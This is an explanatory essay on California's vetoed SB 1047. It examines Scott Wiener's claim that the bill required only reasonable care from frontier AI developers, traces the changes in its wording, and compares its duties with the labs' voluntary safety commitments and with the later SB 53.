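# Scott Wiener's case that SB 1047 asked AI developers only for reasonable precautions

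## What was SB 1047, and how did Wiener defend it?

Senate Bill 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for the ability to cause catastrophes, write and follow a plan for managing that danger, and take reasonable care to prevent the worst outcomes. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

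The bill's author, Scott Wiener, is a Democrat who represents San Francisco in the State Senate. Piper (2024), a journalist who interviewed Wiener that July, wrote that his record on housing and public safety had made him one of the tech industry's favorite legislators, but that SB 1047 had infuriated the industry. In November 2026, San Francisco elected him to succeed Nancy Pelosi in the US House of Representatives in January. Pelosi had backed his opponent, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). She had also opposed SB 1047, calling it "well-intentioned but ill informed" (Fortune, 2024).

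### From outline to veto

Wiener published a first outline in September 2023 as SB 294. It was an intent bill, which lawmakers use to state what the legislature means to do and to get comments before they write the full text. His office wrote of "sweeping safety rules" in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. Frontier AI companies would have had to submit plans stating which risks they tested for, how they meant to improve the tests and what they would do if they saw signs of danger. A reviewing body would have assessed the plans and run its own audits where needed. Companies that failed to take appropriate precautions would have faced "strong liability." The outline also included CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small developers, and identity checks on customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model.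 Both stayed in the final bill.

Eight months later, Wiener was calling the bill "light touch." The shift from "sweeping" was partly presentation, but the bill's contents had also changed. In the final text, for instance, private auditors hired by the developer would do the yearly checks that SB 294 had assigned to the reviewing body.

The full bill followed in early February 2024. The outside groups championing it, known in California as sponsors, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California. The Senate first passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, according to the roll calls in LegiScan's *CA SB1047*. After amendments, the Assembly passed it on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. Those two counts come from FastDemocracy's copy of the official history; Wiener's office announced 49 to 15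 and 29 to 9. The bill reached Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September. In 2025 Wiener returned with another AI safety bill, SB 53, which Anthropic, a large AI developer, endorsed, as KQED (2025) reported.

The bill's wording changed several times. The change that matters most to Wiener's case came in mid-August 2024, when a duty to give "reasonable assurance" became a duty to take "reasonable care." So when Wiener wrote about the bill in May and July, he was describing an earlier version than the one Newsom vetoed.

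### Whom the final text covered, and what it required

The enrolled bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to two kinds of "covered models." The first kind was trained from scratch with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, at a computing cost above $100 million. The second kind was made by fine-tuning an existing covered model, meaning training it further on additional data, with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Developers were to make their own reasonable estimates of these costs from market prices for cloud computing. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, while the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation.

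The $100 million condition was a later addition to the bill. In February, Wiener's office gave that sum as an estimate of what 10^26 operations would cost, and in May the bill still covered models "with similar capabilities" to those above that threshold. By July, the cost had become a separate requirement, a change Wiener said he had made to keep startups out. He also said that month that no publicly released model had exceeded 10^26 operations, so by his account the bill would not have covered any model then on the market.

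The duties roughly followed the order in which a company builds and sells a model. "Critical harm" in the table is the bill's term for catastrophes such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from specified causes.

| When | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|
| Before training | Set up reasonable cybersecurity against theft and misuse of the model |
| | Be able to shut down promptly the training run and every copy under its control |
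| | Write a safety and security protocol, make senior staff responsible for it and publish a redacted copy |
| | Take reasonable care over other appropriate measures against unreasonable risks of critical harm |
| Before release, or any use beyond training and testing | Assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them |
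| | Take reasonable care to install safeguards and to make the model's actions traceable to it |
| | Hold the model back if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Within 30 days of release | Send the state attorney general a statement of compliance signed by a senior officer |
| Each year after | Send a new statement, review the protocol and safeguards and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor and publish a redacted report |
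| Within 72 hours of learning of one | Report any safety incident to the attorney general |

Developers had to consider industry best practice and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, when meeting these duties. The bill also protected employees who told the state about dangers.

### What reasonable care means

"Reasonable care" comes from the law of negligence, under which a person who carelessly injures someone else has to pay for the injury. A grocer who mops her floor and leaves the wet tiles unmarked has probably been negligent if a customer slips and breaks a wrist, because the fall was easy to foresee and a warning sign costs very little. If she puts out a sign and ropes off the aisle, and a customer climbs over the rope and falls, she probably has not been negligent. The law does not require her to guarantee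 that nobody will fall. A court considers what a sensible grocer would have done in her place, given how likely the harm was, how bad it could be and how much trouble the precaution would have taken.

The enrolled bill listed four factors to help courts apply that test to AI: how good a developer's protocol was, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. No single factor was decisive. Comparing a developer with others is much like asking, in a negligence case against a grocer, what other grocers do about wet floors.

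The comparison is limited, though, because a grocer doesn't have to publish a floor-safety plan or pay an auditor to check it, and a customer can claim damages for negligence only after getting hurt. SB 1047 combined the familiar standard with duties that a developer had to carry out even if no accident had occurred.

### Wiener's case as it developed

Wiener defended SB 1047 by arguing that the duty it imposed was reasonable, that the large labs had already promised to do the testing, and that the liability was narrow. He did not give these arguments equal weight from the beginning.

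In February 2024, Senator Scott Wiener defended SB 1047 mainly by arguing that its requirements were reasonable. His office wrote in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that the "small handful" of companies building extremely powerful models must take "reasonable care" to keep them from causing serious harm. It described the duties as "basic precautions," such as safety testing before release and cybersecurity, in line with industry best practice. It mentioned the companies' voluntary commitments only as background.

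Wiener defended the bill most fully in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), dated 20 May, the day before the first Senate vote and after some weeks of criticism on social media. He wrote that a developer would be "in the clear" if its tests turned up nothing extremely hazardous, and would otherwise have to take reasonable steps to "mitigate (not eliminate)" the risk. He said that the testing that companies were already doing "would substantially meet the requirements." He argued that a law was still needed because competition would put companies under growing pressure to cut corners as more money flowed into AI.

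Wiener told people who thought otherwise that AI developers could already be sued. The California Civil Code already requires everyone, including AI developers, to take reasonable care not to cause death, injury or property damage, so anyone harmed by a model can go to court and try to prove a case. Wiener argued that SB 1047 would clarify this vague duty. Only the attorney general could sue under the bill, and its only criminal penalty was for perjury, which Wiener described as intentionally lying to the government.

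The letter also lists three ideas that Wiener says he rejected as too harsh, each of which had prominent backers in the AI world:

- a license from the state before a developer could release a frontier model
- automatic liability, under which a developer would pay for any damage its model caused, however careful it had been
- a right for any member of the public to sue a developer for harm

The claim that Wiener weighed and rejected these ideas rests on his own word, but the enrolled text does omit them. The bill had no licensing scheme, though it did forbid developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Its central duties depended on fault. The attorney general would have enforced the safety duties, and the only private individuals who could sue under the bill were employees whom a developer had silenced or punished for reporting a danger. Lawsuits under existing law would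 have continued as before. Even the strong liability described in the 2023 outline was aimed at companies that failed to take precautions against foreseeable risks.

The tone had sharpened by 1 July 2024, when Wiener answered two of the bill's loudest opponents in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. Y Combinator funds and coaches startups, and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a venture capital firm. Y Combinator had written that developers could go to jail merely for failing to foresee misuse of their software. Wiener called this "categorically false," since perjury requires a deliberate lie, not a wrong prediction. He also made his most absolute claim about liability, that the attorney general could sue "if and only if" a developer failed to evaluate a model or to mitigate catastrophic risk, and a catastrophe then followed. This went further than his May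 letter, in which he had said that the attorney general could also seek civil penalties and could block a model that posed an imminent threat to public safety.

In the same letter, Wiener wrote that the large labs had "already publicly committed" to the testing, and that a law would hold them to that commitment when their leadership changed or new competitors appeared. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and put up "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles."

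Some of the resistance came from Wiener's own party. Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to him on 7 August that she had not expected the bill "to move quickly" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also objected that it dealt with hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination. Wiener replied on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He noted that the outline had been public for nearly a year and that the bill had been through five committees and a floor vote. He was concerned about engineered pathogens and attacks on the power grid or the banks, and he said other California bills dealt with deepfakes and discrimination.

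Wiener called the requirements "modest and straightforward," and pointed out that the bill left out licensing, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had recommended. He now described the "heart" of SB 1047 as making the largest labs carry out evaluations they had repeatedly promised to perform, both to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. This argument assumes that the promises were solid enough for a legal duty to add little burden, but too weak for the public to rely on. Both can be true, but only if the bill and the promises required much the same things.

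The mid-August amendments followed suggestions from Anthropic and others. One of the changes limited the attorney general's power to sue before a catastrophe. In a statement in Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*, Wiener called the amendments "very reasonable" and said he believed they met the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry.

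OpenAI still opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener, and the company argued that regulation belonged at the federal level, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. Wiener's office replied on 21 August in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024). Wiener noted that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision," and inferred that it found the core duties reasonable and workable. That inference is generous, since a company that wants Congress to act instead has little reason to go through a state bill clause by clause. Wiener said this "highly reasonable bill" asked the large labs to do what they had already committed to doing.

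Senator Scott Wiener called SB 1047 a "light touch, commonsense measure" that codified the largest companies' voluntary commitments, in his office's press release *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The release on the final Senate vote repeated the sentence word for word, and neither release mentioned liability.

After the veto, Wiener's office published *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, in which he granted that the labs had made "admirable commitments" but said that such commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public." He said that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers." He also complained that Newsom's objections faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor's office had not raised them while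 there was still time to change the text.

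## Did the bill's wording ask only for reasonable care?

The enrolled bill required reasonable care for its most important duties. The versions Wiener defended in the spring and early summer of 2024 set a standard that was harder to meet. The final text also kept several duties that a developer had to carry out in full, however careful it had been.

### How the central test changed

| Version | What the developer had to be able to show |
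|---|---|
| February and March 2024 | Before training, that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability; if it couldn't, it had to adopt the bill's full set of safeguards |
| June and July 2024 | That its safety plan and tests gave "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Enrolled bill, August 2024 | That it had taken reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed such a risk |

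Wiener's office used the words "reasonable care" in its February press release, but the bill he had just introduced used a different test. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined a hazardous capability as the ability to make one of the listed catastrophes significantly easier to cause. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out such a capability, or anything close to it. The developer had to leave a safety margin and allow for outside experts fine-tuning the model to bring out dangerous abilities. If it ruled out the capability, it had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury.

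The February text included one shortcut, which let a developer rule out the danger if it expected the new model to score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. That would have been little help at the frontier, where companies train new models to beat the old ones.

A developer that couldn't rule out the danger could still train the model as long as no unreasonable risk remained, but it needed cybersecurity, a way to shut the model down and a safety plan. Under the March text, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), a developer that wrongly cleared a model in good faith would also have counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

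The redline in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows that the test's name changed to "limited duty exemption" in April, but its wording stayed the same. By June, "reasonable assurance" had replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility." The California Chamber of Commerce still objected that a developer had to judge a model that did not yet exist, and argued that this would stop companies from training frontier models. That argument went too far, since a developer without the exemption could train under safeguards. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) accepted the objection about judging a model before it existed, and abolished the exemption.

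That June amendment made the bill stricter in two ways. It required every developer of a covered model to follow all the rules, even if the developer's tests found nothing. It also prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The earlier text had required them to "refrain" from releasing such a model, which the committee thought might mean only that they had to try not to.

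### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July that it would support the bill only if legislators changed it substantially. It wanted the state to require each developer to publish a safety plan but let the developer decide what the plan contained. Under this proposal, if a catastrophe occurred, a court would consider the quality of the plan in deciding whether the developer had used reasonable care. Wiener's amendments of 15 August met only some of these requests.

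| Anthropic's request | What the enrolled bill did |
|---|---|
| Leave the contents of the safety plan to the company | Kept a list of things the plan had to cover, but let developers choose their own measures |
| Count the plan's quality when judging reasonable care after a catastrophe | Adopted this, added three more factors and did not confine them to the aftermath of a catastrophe |
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, and gave some of its powers to an existing state agency |
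| Ask for less exact and reproducible test plans before training | Moved the detailed record of tests to before release, but still required enough detail for outsiders to repeat them |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Kept the limit of 72 hours |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Kept them |

Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at one of the bill's sponsors, explained the new standard in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote that because models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm, "reasonable care" would better express the bill's focus on testing and reducing risk.

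The July text's "reasonable assurance" concerns how confident a developer can be in the result, while the August text's "reasonable care" concerns what the developer did. A lab that had run every test known in its field, but still couldn't say with much confidence that its model was safe, might have violated the July text. It might still have satisfied the August text if it also handled the remaining risk sensibly.

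Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) judged that reasonable assurance had probably demanded more than reasonable care, which had hundreds of years of precedent behind it. The change therefore probably weakened the safety requirement but made the law more certain. In a commentary for LawAI, law professor Gabriel Weil had argued that even the earlier standard was too lenient, and that labs should face consequences for a catastrophe whether or not the attorney general could prove that a safety plan had failed to give reasonable assurance. His position is close to the automatic liability Wiener said he had rejected.

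### Which duties had a reasonableness limit

In the version the California Legislature passed, section 22603(a)(3) required a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out measures that, if they worked, would fulfil the developer's duty of reasonable care, and a procedure for testing, with reasonable care, whether the model posed an unreasonable risk. It also had to describe how the tests dealt with later modifications and when the developer would shut the model down. Section 22603(a)(8) added a general duty to use reasonable care in taking any other appropriate measures.

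Section 22603(b) also required developers to take reasonable care, before releasing a model, to put safeguards in place and to make harmful actions traceable to it. These duties fit Wiener's description well.

Section 22603(c) is less straightforward because it banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, without mentioning care. On a literal reading, a developer could have tested diligently, missed a serious danger and still broken the ban. The bill listed four factors for judging whether a developer had taken "reasonable care" but gave no such list for "unreasonable risk." The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which favors the bill, defines the phrase as a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable, but it doesn't specify whether that person knows only what the developer knew. The wording didn't require a court to read the ban in line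 with the rest of the bill, though a court might well have done so.

The bill also required a shutdown capability, a yearly audit, a 72-hour incident report and a signed statement. It made no general exception to these four duties for a developer that had acted reasonably. The 72 hours began when the developer learned of an incident, or of facts that would support a reasonable belief that one had occurred. The statement had to include an assessment of the risk that the safety protocol would not be enough.

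Wiener was open about duties of this kind. His May letter listed the shutdown requirement among the bill's "basic standards." The division also makes some sense, because a company controls whether it hires an auditor but not what a stranger does with its model. But he also wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that if frontier models never developed hazardous capabilities, their developers would have "minimal obligations under this bill beyond testing." That was a fair account while the bill exempted safe models. After the exemption was removed, a developer whose tests found no hazardous capabilities still needed the audit, the signed statement and the rest.

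The legislature later passed a law without most of these requirements. SB 53, enacted in 2025 after SB 1047 was vetoed, left out the annual audits, the 72-hour deadline and the shutdown requirement, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

### Two developers, one dangerous capability

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each find in testing that a new model can write working instructions, which an ordinary person could not find elsewhere, for shutting down a regional power grid. Alder trains its model to refuse such requests, adds a filter to catch those the model fails to refuse, and watches for suspicious accounts, as other labs do with similarly powerful models. Birch releases its model with none of these safeguards. Attackers later use both models to cause a critical harm, and the attorney general sues both companies.

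The court would first assess the quality of each company's protocol. Alder's describes what to do when a test finds a dangerous ability. If Birch's doesn't, it is a poor protocol. The court would then ask how closely each company had followed its protocol. Alder followed its own. If Birch's protocol didn't call for safeguards, Birch might say it had followed its protocol too, but that would only highlight how poor the protocol was. If the protocol did call for safeguards, Birch ignored it.

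The comparison with similar developers also favors Alder, whose protections match those of its peers. The last factor covers both how a developer investigated a risk and how it managed that risk. Both companies investigated well enough to find the problem, but Birch did nothing about it, and its own test report would be some of the best evidence against the company.

*Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI, supports that conclusion with an old case about tugboats. Once radio receivers were available, tugboat operators had a duty to listen for weather warnings, even if that wasn't the custom in their industry. The paper argues that a developer with a risk assessment similarly has a duty to act on it. Birch couldn't have avoided that duty by skipping the tests, since the bill required an assessment before release and took the rigor of the investigation into account.

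As the tugboat case shows, a whole industry can be careless, and the bill made its four factors "relevant but not conclusive," so matching other labs would have helped Alder but not settled the matter. Alder would also have needed good grounds for thinking its safeguards had reduced the risk enough to permit release. Still, its defense would have been much stronger than under the July text, which required its plan and tests to give reasonable assurance and had no list of factors crediting it for keeping up with its peers.

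### Was the standard too vague?

In its August reply to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz called the bill "troublingly vague." The firm pointed out that the bill's text at the time defined "reasonable assurance" only by stating that it did not mean full or practical certainty. Courts might eventually settle the meaning, but the firm expected the uncertainty to discourage developers in the meantime. It added that auditors had no standard measures of AI safety to apply.

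Wiener had answered the general complaint in May by arguing that the bill would clarify existing law by pointing developers to industry practice and to the standards NIST was developing. The August amendments strengthened this reply by replacing the phrase Andreessen Horowitz had singled out and adding the four factors. Some uncertainty remained. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, but it noted that auditors would have to measure compliance with language about "reasonable care." It was also concerned that the bill left unclear how the auditors' work would interact with the state agency's rules.

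Legal writers have continued to argue about whether courts can apply this standard to AI. According to *Acting with AI* (2026), most judges and juries lack the expertise to decide whether an AI system's outputs were reasonable. The paper proposes that courts instead check whether the developer built in specific features that let people oversee the system. SB 1047 took a somewhat similar approach, since its factors dealt with the developer's plan and conduct. A jury could tell fairly easily whether a company had followed its plan, but would probably have needed expert witnesses to judge whether the plan was any good.

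*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a broader objection. It argues that AI is a foundation for other activity, much like electricity, and that any liability regime for frontier developers would probably become strict liability in practice, so they would pay damages no matter how careful they had been. If that is right, Wiener's distinction between reasonable care and automatic liability would disappear once courts applied the law.

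Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, takes nearly the opposite position. He defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis for holding the developers of such models liable, but argues that regulation in advance is also urgently needed. SB 1047 combined negligence liability with regulation in advance.

The courts have not settled this disagreement, but they have begun to hear negligence claims. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleges that her son's dependency on a chatbot led to his suicide. According to the newsletter fathomai, the court let her negligence claim go ahead because she alleged that the developers knew of the product's risks when they released it. The ruling concerned her allegations, so it doesn't establish how much care developers must take.

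### Could developers test for these harms and foresee them?

Anthropic made the best case that the science was too young for detailed rules in its July letter. The company's leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months drafting its safety policy, and applying the policy to a product launch for the first time "uncovered many ambiguities." Anthropic called such policies "wet clay" and warned that the state could lock the industry into poor practices.

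Wiener answered that the bill left out specific technical requirements for this reason, and tied a developer's duties to the current state of the art. Reasonable care suits an immature science, because a court asks what a sensible developer could have done at the time. The weakness is the comparison with other labs, which helps little if none of them yet knows how to test well. By 21 August, Anthropic had written that the amendments had "greatly reduced" its worry about hindering innovation in a fast-changing field.

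Other opponents objected that developers would be liable for what other people did. The Chamber of Commerce wanted liability to fall on the user who meant to do harm, rather than on a developer who could not foresee or block every use. CJAC, a California group that campaigns on civil liability, complained of liability for "failing to predict a harmful use" by others. This objection was stronger against earlier versions of the bill. Even then, Wiener could reply that developers had to look for a short list of catastrophic abilities and take reasonable steps to mitigate the risk, rather than predict every misuse.

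*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that it is dangerous to assume that developers can accurately predict their products' benefits but cannot predict the harms. The paper would let a developer escape liability by blaming a malicious user only if that user had used sophisticated methods to get past the safeguards. Otherwise, a company with weak safeguards could benefit from its own neglect.

In May 2024 Wiener wrote that even the most powerful models of the day lacked the hazardous capabilities described in the bill, that the next generation would probably lack them too, and that frontier models might never have them. Anthropic was more concerned, and told Newsom that August that serious misuse could become possible in as little as one to three years.

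In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, citing a leap in hacking ability, and gave it to selected organizations to help them secure their software (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026).

Anthropic recognized a dangerous kind of ability and acted on it without knowing who might misuse it or how. SB 1047 called for this sort of foresight, and Anthropic's example counts against the claim that developers could not have managed it. Wiener's phrase "mitigate (not eliminate)" still leaves open the hard question of how much mitigation is enough. If a developer removed cyberattack material from a model's training data and the model became only a little worse at hacking, that would be a real precaution, but a court would have to decide whether it was sufficient.

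### Newsom's objection

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover, not to its standard of care. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for applying "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

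He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that developers must adopt safety protocols. His complaint about basic functions is only partly fair. The duty of reasonable care concerned critical harms, so a model that could only draft emails would have needed few safeguards, but it would still have needed the yearly audit and the signed statement.

Newsom's point about size is harder to answer. The Assembly privacy committee had conceded in June that a model trained with a tenth of the bill's computing threshold might one day be able to cause a critical harm, and that models above the threshold might turn out to be harmless. Its solution was the state agency's power to adjust the threshold. But the agency could not change the $100 million minimum training cost, so a dangerous model trained from scratch for less than that would have stayed outside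 the bill until the legislature passed another one.

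## Had the large labs already promised this testing?

By the summer of 2024, the large labs had promised to test their models for catastrophic risks, protect them against theft and publish safety plans. But neither agreement Wiener relied on committed them to yearly audits, signed statements to the state, a way to shut a model down or enforcement by the attorney general.

Wiener's claims became broader as the bill advanced. In May, he wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that the companies' current testing "would substantially meet the requirements." In July, he wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* about their promises to test. By 21 August, when his office answered OpenAI, he was describing the whole bill as a request for the testing the companies had promised, although testing is only one part of it.

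Wiener wanted a law because promises can change with new leadership or competition, which doesn't imply that any lab was acting in bad faith. A lab could sincerely promise to test its models and still cut the testing short two years later because a rival was about to release a better model.

### What the companies signed

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the earlier agreement, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Cohere, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

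The signatories promised internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it could do, for every major release of a model the agreement covered. They said they would give particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological dangers, to hacking, and to whether a model could copy itself. They also promised to limit access to unreleased model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model, and to watch for insiders who might steal them. They would publish a report for each significant release that included their safety evaluations, though they could withhold details of dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible.

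The July 2023 version of the agreement covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, much as Wiener aimed his bill at models that nobody had yet released. No company promised in the agreement to withhold a model that did badly in testing.

Sixteen companies made that further promise at an AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the day the California Senate first passed SB 1047. Nine of them had also signed the White House agreement. The other seven included xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to state the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and how the company would keep risks below them. Each company also promised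 "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risks below those thresholds.

The companies set these thresholds themselves, with advice from governments where appropriate. They could change their approach if they publicly explained why. OpenAI's Anna Makanju welcomed that flexibility in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), praising the emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science."

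### The promises and the bill's duties

The table compares the main duties in the enrolled bill with the closest promise in either agreement.

| Duty in the enrolled bill | Closest promise | Already promised? |
|---|---|---|
| Test for catastrophic abilities before release | Red-teaming (White House); risk assessment before deployment (Seoul) | Yes |
| Protect the model against theft | Security for unreleased weights (both) | Yes |
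| Write and publish a safety plan | Public safety framework (Seoul) | Yes |
| Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Hold back a model that exceeds the company's own thresholds (Seoul) | In part |
| Make senior staff responsible for the plan | Assign roles and resources (Seoul) | In part |
| Record tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them | Publish reports on safety evaluations (White House) | In part |
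| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | "Work toward" sharing information on dangers with governments (White House) | In part |
| Be able to shut down every copy under the developer's control | None | No |
| Hire an outside auditor each year | Explain "how, if at all," outsiders check the company (Seoul) | No |
| Send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance | None | No |
| Answer to the attorney general in court | None | No |

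A shutdown duty would require a company to be able to switch off every copy of a model quickly, but a company could have kept its Seoul promise to halt development without building the means to do that. The promise about outsiders was weaker still, since a company could have kept it by announcing that no outsider checked its work. External red-teaming brings in independent experts to test the model, whereas the bill's auditor would have checked whether the company had obeyed the law.

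A promise and a legal duty could have led to different results even where they looked alike. If a company had set a very high threshold for hacking ability and then released a model that fell just below it, the company would have kept its Seoul promise. Under SB 1047, a court could still have found that the model posed an unreasonable risk, because the company's threshold would not have bound the court.

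Wiener had a reasonable answer to all this. Most of the new duties were there to make the old promises checkable, since the state can't otherwise know whether a lab has done its testing. The White House had also described the promises as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations," and the companies meant them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. So the signatories knew that a law might follow. But Wiener's August wording blurred the difference between expecting regulation and agreeing to an annual audit. His July claim that the labs had already committed to the testing was accurate.

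### What OpenAI's letter conceded

OpenAI had signed both agreements and still opposed the bill. In OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), Jason Kwon argued that chemical, biological and nuclear dangers are matters of national security, and that the federal government has the agencies and specialists to handle them. If states competed for the same few experts, he wrote, the country's expertise would be thinner and its policy more fragmented. He also warned of a patchwork of state laws and of companies leaving California. He favored the White House commitments, President Biden's executive order on AI and a bill in Congress to support the new US AI Safety Institute instead.

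Wiener should have answered the argument about expertise more fully. Judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes rare skills, which a state attorney general's office is unlikely to have. Wiener replied that he too would prefer Congress to act but doubted that it would, and that two national security figures had endorsed the bill. His answer to the argument that companies would leave was stronger, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters.

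Wiener's claim that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision" was slightly overstated. Kwon named the safety and security protocols, enforcement by the attorney general and the planned Board of Frontier Models, and objected to a state running them. He didn't object to safety testing itself or mention the shutdown requirement.

Even so, the letter doesn't support Wiener's inference that OpenAI found those two duties reasonable. Kwon wrote that he was outlining "some of our key concerns" and that OpenAI supported the intent behind "some" of the provisions, so OpenAI may have had objections he didn't list.

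Kwon also conceded that the voluntary commitments had "reinforced our existing practices." If so, the testing itself would have added little burden for OpenAI, as Wiener had argued in May.

The federal alternative has since weakened. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order in 2025, and the federal government has "actively opposed" state attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Rescinding the order also hurts Wiener's case a little, because in May 2024 he cited the standards NIST was writing under it as a source of clarity for developers.

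### Did the companies keep their word?

Four major developers agreed at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, in England, to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, before Wiener wrote his open letter, three of them had not yet given the institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

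The fullest check of the White House promises came a year later, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what they had made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

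OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. The average was 53%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored 13.3%.

These totals are a rough guide to catastrophic risk, since they also give credit for protecting children and supporting work on climate change. Some of the individual indicators are more useful here:

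- Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming in all the risk areas named in the agreement.
- The same two companies were the only ones to show that they shared non-public information with the government.
- Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average for that commitment was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but its company scores don't add up to that.)

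A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The signatories had never agreed to publish evidence for most of the commitments, and a lab that described its security in detail might help a thief. The red-teaming indicator also covered bias, so a company could miss it and still have tested thoroughly for weapons risks. But outsiders could confirm the full range of testing at only two companies, so Wiener's May claim about current practice was hard to verify for the rest. The same finding supports his argument for a law, because Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the lack of any mechanism for monitoring the promises.

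The Seoul promise was easier to check because it called for a published framework, and many companies produced one. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined nine policies published since its earlier analysis. It looked for thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security for model weights, safeguards on use and conditions for halting a release. It also noted that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents.

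Publishing a framework didn't guarantee a good one. The Future of Life Institute (November 2025), which grades AI companies on safety, found that the safeguards in xAI's framework did not match its risk threshold, and it found no public framework for three other companies. A company that never signed at Seoul had no obligation to publish a framework, but a law could have required one.

### What SB 53 made binding

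Wiener used the same argument for his next bill, SB 53. In September 2025 his office wrote in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments." That description fits SB 53 better than it fitted SB 1047, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, much as the Seoul signatories had promised to do, and then to follow it.

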